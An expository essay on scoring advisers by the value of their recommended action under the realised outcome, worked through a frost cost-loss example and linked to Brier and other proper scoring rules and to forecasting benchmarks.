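# Scoring a recommendation by the value it yields under the realised outcome

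## What does it mean to score a recommendation by its value?

A decision-value score is a rule for paying an adviser. The adviser recommends an action, an outcome follows, and the adviser receives what the recommended action was worth under that outcome, whether or not anyone took the action. Such rules address an old problem in buying advice. The buyer wants to know what the adviser really thinks is best but cannot check, so the payment must give the adviser a reason to be honest. Della Penna (2026) gives the rule in this form in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, for settings where language models write or process paid advice. Its ingredients come from weather forecasting and contracts for experts, and most of them are much older than the paper.

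The adviser is the person or system that holds private information and recommends an action. The principal chooses the action and bears its consequences. Both know which actions are available and which outcomes are possible, and exactly one of those outcomes will occur. A value table, written v(a, y), gives what each action a is worth to the principal if the outcome is y. The label is the outcome as somebody records it to determine payment. The distinction between label and outcome matters much more when the label is a committee's judgement of how a project went than when it is a thermometer's record of an overnight frost.

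If the adviser recommends a and the label turns out to be y, the adviser's score is v(a, y). The score depends only on a and y, not on how confident the adviser sounded or what the principal did next.

### A frost warning

A farmer must decide each evening whether to protect fruit trees in blossom from frost. Protection costs 30 whether or not frost comes. Without protection, the farmer loses 100 if frost comes and nothing otherwise. The figures are invented, but this kind of payoff table has a long history.

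| Action | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the crop | −30 | −30 |
| Leave it | −100 | 0 |

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model, and Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to Ångström in 1922. Lazo (2004), in a workshop talk on the value of forecasts, shows the same frost table with letters instead of numbers and credits it to Nelson and Winter.

To compare the two actions before the outcome is known, the farmer needs their expected values. An action's expected value is the average of its entries in the table, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Let p be the probability of frost. Protecting the crop has an expected value of −30 at every p, and leaving it has an expected value of −100p, so protecting is better when p exceeds 0.3. In general, the threshold is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. Real growers should protect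 their crops at much lower probabilities of frost. Richardson cites a ratio of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists, from work by Murphy in 1977.

Suppose the adviser puts the probability of frost at 0.4. Its expected score is −30 if it recommends protection and 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 0 = −40 if it recommends leaving the crop. Faithful advice means recommending an action with the highest expected value to the principal, given what the adviser knows. Here that action is protection. The margin, which is the expected score the adviser loses by departing from faithful advice, is 10. The margin grows as the adviser's belief moves away from the threshold. It is only 1 at a belief of 0.31, but 60 at a belief of 0.9.

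The adviser's score does not depend on what the farmer does. If the adviser recommends protection, the farmer does nothing and frost comes, the farmer loses 100. The adviser scores −30, the entry for protection under frost, just as it would have if the farmer had lit heaters. If the adviser instead recommends leaving the crop, but the farmer protects it and frost comes, the farmer loses 30 and the adviser scores −100. This scoring works only if the farmer's choice does not affect the label. The label can therefore be a temperature reading from outside the orchard, but not a count of dead blossom, because heaters save blossom. Della Penna uses the term action-neutrality for the general assumption that the adviser's report does not change the probability distribution of the label.

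Few advisers would accept a contract under which they expect to lose 30 even when they give the better recommendation. The farmer can add a fixed fee, which Della Penna's payment formula allows as long as the fee does not depend on the adviser's own report. A fee of 100 raises the expected payments from −30 and −40 to 70 and 60, and the margin is still 10. Scaling the score down shrinks the margin. If the farmer pays the fee plus a tenth of the score, the adviser expects 97 or 96, so giving the worse recommendation costs it only 1.

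### Where the adviser's belief comes from

Suppose frost comes on one night in ten at this time of year. That is the adviser's prior belief, held before it looks at tonight's weather. It then sees a signal, say a clear sky and dry air, which appears on 60 per cent of frosty nights and 10 per cent of the others. Out of 100 nights, 6 have both the signal and frost, and 9 have the signal without frost. Given the signal, the probability of frost is 6 in 15, or 0.4. This revised probability is the adviser's posterior belief, and calculating it this way applies Bayes' rule.

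With the same numbers, a farmer who knows only that frost comes one night in ten leaves the crop unprotected every night and loses 10 a night on average. A farmer who learns about the signal protects the crop on 15 nights in 100, at a cost of 450, and loses 100 on each of the 4 frosts that come without the signal. The total is 850, or 8.5 a night. The adviser's information is therefore worth 1.5 a night to the farmer, but only if the adviser passes it on.

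Whether it does so depends on its incentives. The standard way to study these is to look for a Bayesian best response, which is a report that maximises the adviser's expected payoff given its information and its beliefs about what others will do. In the frost example nobody else affects the payment, so the adviser only has to compare −30 with −40. Where the label comes partly from other advisers' reports, the adviser also has to guess what they will say. Della Penna shows that faithful advice is a Bayesian best response under the decision-value score, provided that action-neutrality holds and the adviser has no stake, meaning that it gains nothing from the principal's decision apart from the score.

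A result like this can hold even if the adviser has no disposition to be honest, but the adviser must work out its best response. Della Penna grants that the guarantee does not show that a particular language model will find that response.

### From scoring forecasts to scoring advice

The first scores of this kind rewarded forecasts. A scoring rule takes a forecast, usually a set of probabilities, and the outcome that occurred, and returns a number. The best-known example comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), written at the US Weather Bureau. Brier worried that verification schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system", so that a forecaster might "forecast something other than what he thinks will occur".

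Brier's remedy is to take the probability that the forecaster gave each possible outcome, subtract 1 if that outcome occurred or 0 if it did not, square the differences, add them up, and average the sums over all the occasions. In this form the score is a penalty that runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst. Brier illustrates it with ten forecasts of rain, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts score 0.19, whereas someone with no skill who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42.

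The squares are what remove the temptation. Take a forecaster who believes that the probability of frost is p and reports f. If frost comes, the penalty is 2(1 − f)², and if it does not, the penalty is 2f². Weighting these by p and 1 − p and rearranging gives an expected penalty of

2(f − p)² + 2p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise. If the forecaster believes the probability of frost is 0.4, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.48. Reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.50, and reporting 0 raises it to 0.80.

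A scoring rule is proper if an honest report gives the forecaster their best expected score, and strictly proper if only an honest report does. Brier's rule is strictly proper. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show why the difference matters with a rule that pays the expert $5 whatever happens. The rule is proper because no report earns more than an honest one, but it isn't strictly proper because a dishonest report earns the same $5.

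Brier also noted the complaint that the forecasts that score best may not be the most useful. His own score does not address this. A farmer whose threshold is 0.3 cares a lot whether the true probability is 0.25 or 0.35, but hardly at all whether it is 0.7 or 0.8. One response is to ask for an action instead of a probability and pay according to the result. Chen and colleagues describe a company that is choosing between solar and wind energy. It asks a single expert which to build and offers the expert a percentage of the realised profit. The expert then has the same goal as the company, so the company can follow the expert's recommendation.

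The thresholds in such contracts have the same form as the farmer's. In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025), an adviser recommends either a safe action worth nothing or a risky project that gains G if it succeeds and loses L if it fails. The project is worth doing when its probability of success exceeds L/(G + L). Leaving the crop unprotected is a similar risk. Compared with protection, it gains 30 on a mild night and loses 70 on a frosty one, so the farmer should take the risk only when the probability of a mild night exceeds 70/100. This is the same as the earlier condition that the probability of frost is below 0.3.

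A share of profit, though, depends on the action the company takes. If the expert recommends solar and the company builds wind, the expert's income depends on wind. The decision-value score instead pays on the recommended action, and Della Penna says it applies "whether or not the principal follows it". This demands more of the label, which must show what the recommended action would have yielded even if the company did something else. A thermometer reading and the value table together show what either of the farmer's actions would have yielded, but a wind farm's profits do not show what a solar farm would have earned.

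### Paying for influence, approval or hindsight

Principals often reward advisers in ways that resemble the decision-value score and have quite different effects.

The simplest alternative is to pay the adviser a fixed amount, say 10, whenever the farmer follows its advice. Suppose the farmer thinks frost unlikely, always accepts advice to leave the crop, and accepts advice to protect it half the time. The adviser then expects 10 from "leave it" and 5 from "protect it", so it recommends leaving the crop whatever it believes about the chance of frost. If it puts that chance at 0.4, the farmer's expected loss is 40. The faithful recommendation, "protect it", would have reduced the expected loss to 35, even with the farmer ignoring it half the time. The payment gives the adviser its own interest in the farmer's decision, and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*,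 points out that an expert with such an interest has a clear reason to misreport.

Some current evaluations include a reward of this sort. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for investment advisers, gives 70 per cent of its total score to investors' outcomes and risk control, 20 per cent to business value and 10 per cent to the quality of the dialogue. Influence makes up 30 per cent of business value, and so 6 per cent of the total, while client retention and assets under management make up the rest of business value. This weight is small, and an adviser that breaches the benchmark's compliance rules scores zero overall, but when two recommendations are worth nearly the same to the client, the adviser still scores higher for the one the client will accept.

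Approval can mislead even more badly. A farmer who hates spending money might mark advice out of ten on the evening it arrives, giving 8 to "leave it" and 5 to "protect it". An adviser paid according to the mark would recommend leaving the crop even when certain of frost, which would cost the farmer 70. Asking for the mark after the outcome is known doesn't fully solve the problem. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith recast the fable as a cost-loss problem, in which villagers pay a cost to run up the hill and lose sheep if they stay at home when the wolf is real. If the run costs 5 and the wolf takes sheep worth 100, the boy should shout whenever the probability of a wolf exceeds 0.05. But at a probability of 0.1, nine out of ten of his alarms will be false, so a boy who depends on the villagers' goodwill will soon learn to keep quiet even when he should shout.

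Paying an adviser for agreement with hindsight can lead to bad advice, although it sounds more objective. Under this rule, the adviser is paid 1 if it recommended the action that turned out best. At a belief of 0.4, leaving the crop will turn out best with probability 0.6, so the adviser recommends it, and the farmer's expected loss is 40 instead of 30. The adviser makes the same bad recommendation at every belief between 0.3 and 0.5. For a real orchardist with a threshold of 0.05, the advice is bad at beliefs between 0.05 and 0.5, which probably covers most of the nights when a warning would be useful.

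Counting matches fails here because it treats a wasted 30 and an avoidable loss of 70 as equal mistakes. Suppose the principal instead charges the adviser the difference in value between the recommended action and the best one in hindsight. At a probability of 0.4, the expected charge is 0.6 × 30 = 18 for "protect it" and 0.4 × 70 = 28 for "leave it". This restores the margin of 10, because the charge differs from the decision-value score only by an amount that depends on the weather and not on the advice.

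Even with the right payment, the score from a single night is weak evidence of whether a recommendation was good. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) point out in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that carrying an umbrella on a day that stays dry is not necessarily a bad decision, and that a fair assessment compares the choice with what the forecast justified. An adviser who believes the probability is 0.4 and faithfully says "protect it" will, on six such nights in ten, score 30 less than one who says "leave it", and on the other four will score 70 more.

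## When does the adviser do best by recommending what it believes is best?

Corollary 2 in Della Penna's *Beyond Self-Resolution*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, shows that faithful advice is a best response under the decision-value score. The three-sentence proof uses the fact that no number on a list is greater than the largest one. Anyone can check it, so readers need not rely much on the preprint's authority. The conditions deserve more attention because they can easily fail in practice.

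### What the corollary claims

Della Penna's model allows reports in free prose. The institution that runs the scheme converts each report into an official record of its claims and recommendation, a step Della Penna calls hardening. The symbols below follow the preprint but omit the subscripts that distinguish advisers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Frost example |
|---|---|---|
| s | The signal, which only the adviser sees | Clear sky and dry air |
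| r | The report the adviser submits | A paragraph about tonight's weather |
| e | The hardened advice record that the report produces | Frost probability 0.4, protect the crop |
| φ(s) | The record that a faithful report produces after signal s | The same record |
| α(e) | The recommended action in the record | Protect the crop |
| Y° | The label | Frost, on a thermometer outside the orchard |
| G | The part of the payment that depends on the advice | −30 |
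| b | The part that the adviser's report cannot affect | A fee of 100 |
| w | The adviser's stake in the decision | 0 |

The adviser's payoff is G + b + w. Y° is the label the institution intends to produce. Della Penna deals separately with leakage, where the label actually used differs from Y°.

Suppose that G = v(α(e), Y°), that w = 0, and that the adviser's report does not change the distribution of Y°. Let E[v(a, Y°) | s] be the expected value of action a given the signal s. As a corollary, faithful advice is a Bayesian best response if this expected value is at least as large for α(φ(s)), the action in the faithful record, as for any action that an admissible report could recommend.

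In words, there are four conditions:

- The payment is v(a, y) for the recommended action, plus at most a term that the adviser cannot affect.
- The report does not change the probability distribution of the label, which is action-neutrality.
- The adviser has no stake in the decision.
- The faithful action is the best of those the adviser can recommend.

### The proof, line by line

Fix a signal s and let the adviser consider any report r. Its expected payoff is

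U(r) = E[v(α(e), Y°) + b + w | s, r].

This line uses the condition on the form of the payment. It also assumes that the adviser is risk neutral, because an adviser that dislikes risk may not rank reports by their average payment. Della Penna builds in this assumption by defining the adviser's utility as the sum of money and other benefits. Chen and colleagues state it explicitly and call it arguably reasonable when the reward is fairly small.

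Since the adviser has no stake, w is zero. The term b depends on other advisers' records, outside data and chance. The report changes none of these, so b has the same expected value, B, for every report:

U(r) = E[v(α(e), Y°) | s, r] + B.

The r after the bar still allows each report to bring its own probabilities for the label. Action-neutrality removes it. Each label y now has a single probability, P(y | s), whichever report the adviser sends, and the expected value of an action is

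V(a) = the sum over all labels y of P(y | s) × v(a, y).

There is a small gap to close here. Della Penna's assumption fixes the distribution of the label given every adviser's signal, and this adviser knows only its own. But it can average over what the others may have seen, and its report does not affect that either. So

U(r) = V(α(e)) + B.

The report now affects U only through the action it recommends. By the remaining condition, no action the adviser can recommend has a larger V than the faithful one, so no report has a larger U than a faithful report, which completes the proof.

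The last step compares only the actions on the adviser's menu. Suppose the farmer also owns fans that cost 10 to run and cut the frost loss from 100 to 40. At a frost probability of 0.4, the fans have an expected value of −10 − 0.4 × 40 = −26, which beats protection at −30. If the report form offers only "protect it" and "leave it", the adviser's best response is "protect it", and the farmer misses the better option. If the form includes fans but the scheme's definition of faithful advice ignores them, the adviser earns more by recommending fans than by giving the advice the scheme counts as faithful.

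The proof also assumes that the adviser knows the value table, since otherwise it cannot tell which action has the largest V. Suppose it thinks frost would cost the farmer 60 when the true figure is 100. Its threshold is then 30/60 = 0.5, so at a belief of 0.4 it recommends in good faith leaving the crop, at an expected cost to the farmer of 10. Della Penna has the institution publish the principal's objective along with the payment rules. In Chen and colleagues' model, the expert sees the scoring rule and so does not need to know the decision maker's preferences. The decision-value score uses the value table as its scoring rule, so an adviser who knows the rule also knows the table.

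The corollary follows from expected-value maximisation, because faithful advice maximises V by definition and the score equals V on average. The same reasoning applies to a share of profit, the simplest good contract in Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, where the principal always follows the advice.

### One adviser or several

Della Penna claims a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for forecasts (Corollary 1), meaning that every adviser's way of reporting is a best response to the others'. For recommendations, Della Penna claims only a best response, which concerns a single adviser.

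The difference hardly matters when the label is a thermometer reading, because no adviser's report affects another's score. If faithful advice is best for each of them separately, all of them giving it is an equilibrium. The difference matters a lot when the label comes from other advisers. Suppose the farmer has no thermometer and scores each of two advisers against the other's report of whether frost came. If both report "no frost" every morning, both do best by recommending "leave it" every evening, whatever the sky looks like. This is also an equilibrium, but the farmer loses the crop whenever frost comes. The condition on the faithful action fails here because the action that scores best against this label is no longer the one that is best for the farmer.

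For some of the preprint's more general results, Della Penna uses a stronger notion, the signal-ex-post equilibrium, in which no adviser would want to change its report even after learning all the other advisers' signals, but not the label. Corollary 2 does not guarantee this. Suppose a second adviser measures the wind. Of the 15 nights in 100 with a clear sky and dry air, 5 are breezy and 1 of those brings frost, while 10 are calm and 5 of those bring frost. The first adviser sees only the sky, puts the probability of frost at 0.4 and recommends protection. If it then learned that the night was breezy, it would lower that probability to 0.2 and would rather have said "leave it", which has an expected score of −20, compared with −30 for protection.

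An even stronger requirement is that no adviser regrets its report after seeing the label itself. The frost score doesn't meet that either, because an adviser who said "protect it" before a mild night would have scored 30 more by saying "leave it".

### How strong is the incentive?

A farmer who hears from both advisers would like to know their evidence as well as their recommendations, but the decision-value score gives the advisers no reason to report their evidence accurately. An adviser that believes the probability is 0.4 can report 0.95, still recommend protection, and earn the same. Della Penna defines a faithful report as one whose whole record matches the signal, so some unfaithful reports earn as much as faithful ones. Corollary 1, which covers payment for forecasts under a strictly proper scoring rule, includes a condition under which the equilibrium is strict. Corollary 2 has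 no such condition, and it couldn't have one for the full record unless the record contained only the action.

For the recommendation alone, the proof establishes slightly more than Della Penna claims. Any action that is not among the best has a strictly smaller V, so recommending it strictly lowers the adviser's expected payment. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a score with this property strictly proper with respect to the recommendation. They allow several truthful reports because several actions may tie for best.

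In the frost example, the two actions tie at a belief of p = 0.3, where both have an expected value of −30. Either recommendation is then faithful, and a farmer who knows only what the adviser knows has no reason to prefer one. Some actions are never better than tied for best. Protecting half the orchard costs 15 and loses 50 in a frost, so its expected value is −15 − 50p. This ties with the other two actions at p = 0.3 and is worse than the better of them at every other belief, so the score never gives the adviser a positive reason to recommend it. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025), which models a researcher questioning people about their beliefs after they have chosen an action, excludes such actions by assuming that every action is uniquely best at some belief.

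Many different beliefs can lead to the same advice. As *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) puts it, a scoring rule gives an action its "meaning" by setting the range of beliefs for which it is optimal. Under the farmer's table, "protect it" means that the adviser puts the chance of frost at 0.3 or more, and "leave it" means anything from 0 to 0.3. An orchardist with a threshold of 0.05 who overheard "leave it" could not tell whether the adviser's estimate was above or below her threshold, so she would learn much less than she would from a direct answer to her own question.

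The adviser's incentive to choose the right side of the threshold also varies greatly with p. The expected value of protecting the crop minus that of leaving it is 100p − 30, so the margin between the two recommendations is |100p − 30|.

| Belief in frost, p | Expected score for "protect it" | Expected score for "leave it" | Faithful advice | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −30 | −5 | Leave it | 25 |
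| 0.20 | −30 | −20 | Leave it | 10 |
| 0.29 | −30 | −29 | Leave it | 1 |
| 0.30 | −30 | −30 | Either | 0 |
| 0.31 | −30 | −31 | Protect it | 1 |
| 0.40 | −30 | −40 | Protect it | 10 |
| 0.60 | −30 | −60 | Protect it | 30 |
| 0.90 | −30 | −90 | Protect it | 60 |
| 1.00 | −30 | −100 | Protect it | 70 |

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the same quantity for forecasts the divergence. It is the expected score from quoting what you believe minus the expected score from quoting something else. Under a strictly proper rule, it is positive for every forecast that differs from your belief, however slightly. Under the frost score, the adviser can misstate its belief without lowering its expected score, as long as the forecast it states is on the same side of 0.3 as its belief.

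The margin equals what the farmer would expect to lose by following the wrong recommendation, so the incentive is weakest where bad advice does least harm. But the margin equals the farmer's expected loss only if the adviser receives the full score. If it receives a tenth of the score, a temptation worth 1 to the adviser is enough to change its recommendation at any belief between 0.2 and 0.4, and near the ends of that range the farmer expects to lose almost 10.

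This also limits how Corollary 2 fits with the rest of the preprint. Della Penna's later guarantees need a positive lower bound on the margin, taken over all signals and all reports that change the hardened record. With a decision-value score, that bound is zero if the record includes evidence the adviser can alter without changing its recommendation. Getting a positive bound requires counting only changes of recommendation and ruling out signals that leave the adviser at or very near the threshold. The bound is positive in the frost example because the adviser has only two possible beliefs, 0.4 when it sees the signal and 4/85 (about 0.05) when it doesn't, so the smallest margin is 10.

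### Which changes to the payment are safe?

Besides adding a fixed fee, the principal can safely multiply the score by a positive constant c and add a term k(y) that depends only on the label. The adviser's expected payment for recommending a is then cV(a) + K, where K is the expected value of k(y). Action-neutrality makes K the same for every report, so the ranking of actions does not change. Gneiting and Raftery note that, for forecasts, adding a function of the outcome to a proper scoring rule similarly leaves it proper.

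One useful choice is to subtract the value of a default action. If the default is to leave the crop, the adviser gets nothing for "leave it", gains 70 for "protect it" when frost comes and loses 30 when it doesn't. If the adviser believes the chance of frost is 0.4, the expected payment for "protect it" is 0.4 × 70 − 0.6 × 30 = 10, so its margin over "leave it" is unchanged. A faithful adviser now never expects to lose money, and the farmer pays nothing for advice to do what she would have done anyway.

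The baseline can also be the value of another adviser's earlier recommendation. Chen and colleagues describe prediction markets that pay each expert for the improvement over the previous forecast. They warn that an expert who can forecast more than once may profit by misleading the others first and correcting them later.

With two actions and two outcomes, any proposed change to the score can be tested using just two numbers: how much more the adviser receives for "protect it" than for "leave it" if frost comes, and how much less if it doesn't. The adviser's threshold is the second number divided by the sum of the two. For the original score, that is 30/(70 + 30), or 0.3.

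| Payment to the adviser | Extra for "protect it" in frost | Extra for "protect it" without frost | Adviser's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-value score | 70 | −30 | 0.30 |
| A tenth of the score, plus any fixed fee | 7 | −3 | 0.30 |
| Score minus the value of leaving the crop | 70 | −30 | 0.30 |
| Score, with a charge of 12 for each warning | 58 | −42 | 0.42 |
| Score, with losses capped at 50 | 20 | −30 | 0.60 |
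| Score, settled only after a frost | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Score as a fraction of the night's possible range | 1 | −1 | 0.50 |

The penalty for warnings breaks the adviser's incentive to recommend what it believes is best, because the penalty depends on the recommendation. A farmer might introduce one to discourage false alarms, and an adviser that believes the event has a probability of 0.4 would then withhold a warning it thinks is best for the farmer.

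The cap on losses is easier to overlook because it may come from the adviser's inability to pay rather than from the contract. If the adviser can lose at most 50, a missed frost costs it 50 instead of 100, and it recommends leaving the crop unprotected whenever it puts the chance of frost below 0.6. The farmer can avoid this by scaling the score down and adding a fee. A tenth of the score plus 10 pays 7 for "protect it" and either 0 or 10 for "leave it", so the adviser never owes anything and the threshold stays at 0.3. However, the adviser then expects to gain only a tenth as much from giving the better recommendation.

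A farmer who settles up only after a frost, when there are losses to explain, gives the adviser no reason ever to say "leave it". Choosing the nights by coin toss would avoid this problem, because the result is unrelated to the weather.

The last row of the table resembles the skill score that meteorologists often report, which is the forecaster's average score minus that of a reference strategy, divided by the gap between the scores of an ideal forecast and the reference. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The frost table shows how this can happen on a single night. If the reference is the worse action in hindsight and the ideal is the better one, the gap is 70 on a frosty night and 30 on a mild one. The adviser then scores 1 for the better action and 0 for the worse, whatever the sums at stake. This again pays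 the adviser for agreeing with hindsight, with the same threshold of 0.5.

Over many nights the problem should shrink, because one night's weather has little effect on a season's total. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1973 result by Murphy that, for the skill score based on Brier's rule, the gain from shading forecasts becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. They think similar arguments may apply to other scores. A farmer who wants to report the adviser's performance as a percentage would therefore do better to calculate it over a whole season and to base the adviser's pay on the plain score.

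## How does scoring an action differ from scoring a probability forecast?

A farmer who worries about frost can ask an adviser what to do, or she can ask how likely frost is and decide for herself. The two requests are closely related, because any value table gives a proper scoring rule for forecasts, and the Brier score measures the average loss of many farmers with different costs. But a forecast makes the adviser reveal more than a recommendation does, and it can help people whose costs the adviser doesn't know.

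### Turning a value table into a scoring rule

Suppose the farmer asks for the probability of frost, finds the best action for that probability, and scores the adviser by the value of that action under the realised outcome. With the frost table, any report of 0.3 or more scores −30 whether or not frost comes. A lower report scores −100 if frost comes and 0 if it doesn't.

This rule is proper because an honest report leads to the action with the highest expected value under the adviser's true belief. Faithful advice is a best response for the same reason. The argument holds for any number of actions and outcomes, provided that every belief has a best action.

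Statisticians and economists have long known this construction. Dawid (2007), in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, builds a proper scoring rule from a set of outcomes, a set of actions and a loss function. He calls the action with the smallest expected loss under a given distribution the Bayes act. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call the result a revelation principle: the adviser reveals its belief, and the scoring rule simulates the best decision for that belief. They prove that any signal is worth the same under the scoring rule as in the original decision.

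A drawback of probability forecasts is that the full list of probabilities can be very long when there are many possible outcomes, whereas a recommendation only has to name an action.

### The shape of the expected score

Let G(p) be the expected score of an adviser that believes p and reports it honestly. In the frost example,

G(p) = the larger of −30 and −100p.

The graph falls in a straight line from 0 at p = 0 to −30 at p = 0.3, and is flat after that. It is convex, meaning a straight line joining any two points on the graph never passes below it. Other value tables for a yes-or-no event give graphs of the same kind, with one straight piece for each action that is best over some range of beliefs. Conversely, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) show in *U-Calibration* that any proper scoring rule whose expected score consists of straight pieces comes from some decision problem.

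The adviser's expected loss from reporting q while believing p is

D(p, q) is the expected value at p of the action that is best at p, minus the expected value at p of the action that is best at q.

This is also the principal's regret, what she expects to lose by acting on the report instead of the adviser's true belief. Mathematicians call D a Bregman divergence. For the frost score, it equals the margin, |100p − 30|, when p and q are on opposite sides of 0.3, and zero when they are on the same side.

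Unlike the action score, the Brier score gives every misreport a higher expected penalty than an honest report. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for all outcomes. With two outcomes the squared errors are equal, so many later authors keep only one and use (q − y)² as the penalty, where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An adviser that believes p but reports q then raises its expected penalty by (q − p)². The table compares the two scores for an adviser that believes 0.4, with the Brier penalty multiplied by 100 so that both have a range of 100.

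| Reported probability | Expected loss, frost score | Expected loss, Brier penalty × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 12.25 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 2.25 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 30.25 |

The zeros at 0.35 and 0.95 appear because the frost score shows only whether the adviser's belief is above or below 0.3. All reports along a straight piece of G lead to the same action, so they get the same score. A score is strictly proper only if G curves everywhere, so the frost score is proper but not strictly proper.

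The farmer would learn more from a recommendation if there were more actions to choose from. If she adds the fans from the earlier example, they are the best choice at beliefs between 1/6 and 1/2. G then has two bends, and an honest recommendation shows which of three ranges the belief is in. But G still has some straight pieces with any finite list of actions.

Divergence also explains the value of information. Chen and Waggoner prove that the gain from a signal always equals the average divergence between the belief after the signal and the belief before it. The frost signal raises the farmer's belief from 0.1 to 0.4 on 15 per cent of nights, and the divergence is then 10. On the other nights the belief falls to 4/85, and the divergence is zero because the farmer leaves the crop at either belief. The average is 1.5 a night, which is what the signal is worth to the farmer.

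### How many farmers make a Brier score

To get from value tables back to the Brier score, imagine a whole district of farmers who hear the same forecast q. Each would lose a crop worth 1 in a frost. Protection costs t, which varies evenly across the district from 0 to 1. A farmer's threshold is then simply t. Those with t below q protect their crops and pay t, and the others lose y, which is 1 if frost comes and 0 if it doesn't. Their average loss is

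∫₀^q t dt + ∫_q^1 y dt = q²/2 + y(1 − q).

Because y is either 0 or 1, y² = y, and the right-hand side can take the form

(q − y)²/2 + y/2.

The first term is half the Brier penalty. The second doesn't depend on the forecast, because even farmers who knew frost was coming would pay an average of 1/2 for protection. So if one forecaster's average Brier penalty is 0.02 lower than another's on the same nights, farmers who follow the better forecaster save an average of 0.01 a night.

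Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, reaches the same score without the extra term because he subtracts the unavoidable loss first. What remains is t for a farmer who protects the crop needlessly and 1 − t for one who fails to protect it before a frost. He also gives a general version, based on a theorem that M. J. Schervish published in 1989. Attach a weight m(t) to each threshold, equal to how common that threshold is multiplied by how much is typically at stake for people who have it. The forecaster's penalty is then

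- ∫_q^1 (1 − t) m(t) dt if the event happens, and
- ∫₀^q t m(t) dt if it doesn't.

Every choice of weights gives a proper scoring rule, and the rule is strictly proper if the weight is positive almost everywhere. Levinstein notes that, with some generalisation, the method produces all proper scoring rules for a yes-or-no event apart from a few uninteresting ones. The frost score and the Brier score therefore belong to one family and differ only in whose decisions they count.

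| Where the weight lies | Resulting score |
|---|---|
| All of it at 0.3 | The frost score, apart from its scale and a term that depends only on the weather |
| All of it at 0.5 | The proportion of wrong yes-or-no calls |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | The Brier score |
| Mostly near 0 and 1, as 1/(t(1 − t)) | The logarithmic score, which charges minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened |
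| More in the middle than at the ends | The spherical score |

The forecasts with the best Brier scores may not be the most useful. Orchardists protect their crops when the forecast chance of frost exceeds a threshold, which is between about 0.02 and 0.05. Suppose the chance is 0.06 and a forecaster says 0.01. The expected Brier penalty rises by 0.0025, but none of the orchardists protect their crops, and if their thresholds vary evenly over that range they lose an average of 0.025 each. Now suppose the chance is 0.5 and the forecaster says 0.6. The expected penalty rises by 0.01, four times as much, but the orchardists lose nothing because they protect their crops either way. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, which is reasonable for a forecaster who knows nothing about the users, but one who serves orchardists could do much better by giving more weight to their thresholds.

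Levinstein was interested in a problem for epistemologists who hold that accuracy is the only thing that makes a belief good as a belief, and who derive rules of rational belief from measures of inaccuracy. Their arguments need strictly proper measures, but it is hard to say why accuracy alone should rule out the others. For example, one natural measure that is not strictly proper adds up the distances between a person's degrees of belief and the truth. Suppose a ball is drawn at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. Whichever ball is drawn, a person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 is off by 4/3 in total, while a person who absurdly gives each colour a probability of 0 is off by only 1.

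Levinstein starts from decisions. Someone who doesn't yet know which bets she will face can value a degree of belief by the losses she expects it to lead to. If she thinks she might face a bet at any threshold, the resulting measure is strictly proper. Its exact form depends on the bets she expects. For the chance that a house will burn down, the difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 matters a good deal to someone buying insurance, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million doesn't. For rain, most decisions depend on whether the probability is above or below about one half.

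The argument assumes that neither the person's beliefs nor her actions change the chance of the event, an assumption close to action-neutrality. It also assumes that beliefs matter only for their practical results. Levinstein acknowledges that a philosopher who values accuracy for its own sake can accept the mathematics and still want another justification.

### Do the most accurate forecasters earn the most?

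If different scores represent different users, they may rank the same forecasters differently. Prediction markets can be used to check this, because each market price gives bettors a decision to make. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) presents Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which language models forecast events traded on these markets. The benchmark scores each model by its Brier penalty and by how much money it would have made by betting.

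Under the betting rule, the model stakes $1 on every market. If its probability is at least the price of "yes", it buys "yes" contracts, which pay $1 each if the event happens. Otherwise it buys "no" contracts, which pay $1 each if the event doesn't happen. A return of 1 means that it broke even. The rule is a two-action decision with the market price as the threshold. At price t, a dollar buys 1/t "yes" contracts or 1/(1 − t) "no" contracts, so a bettor who believes p and bets on the wrong side expects to make |p − t|/(t(1 − t)) less than on the other side. The logarithmic score's weight has the same divisor, so mistakes about long shots and near-certainties count for much more than they do under the Brier score.

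Market prices also move with the news, whereas a farmer's threshold depends on the cost of heaters, which has nothing to do with whether frost will come tonight. The mixture argument does not allow for this difference. A model that always matched the market would have a good Brier score but no advantage in betting. Yang and colleagues therefore call the Brier score an absolute measure and the return a relative one.

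A less accurate forecaster can make more money. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6 and the price of a bet that pays $1 is $0.50 on either side. A forecast of 0.49 is off by 0.11 and leads to a "no" bet, with an expected return of $0.80 per dollar bet. A forecast of 0.9 is off by 0.3 but leads to a "yes" bet, with an expected return of $1.20 per dollar bet.

Prophet Arena's results cover 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. The researchers tested 23 models and picked five to represent the range.

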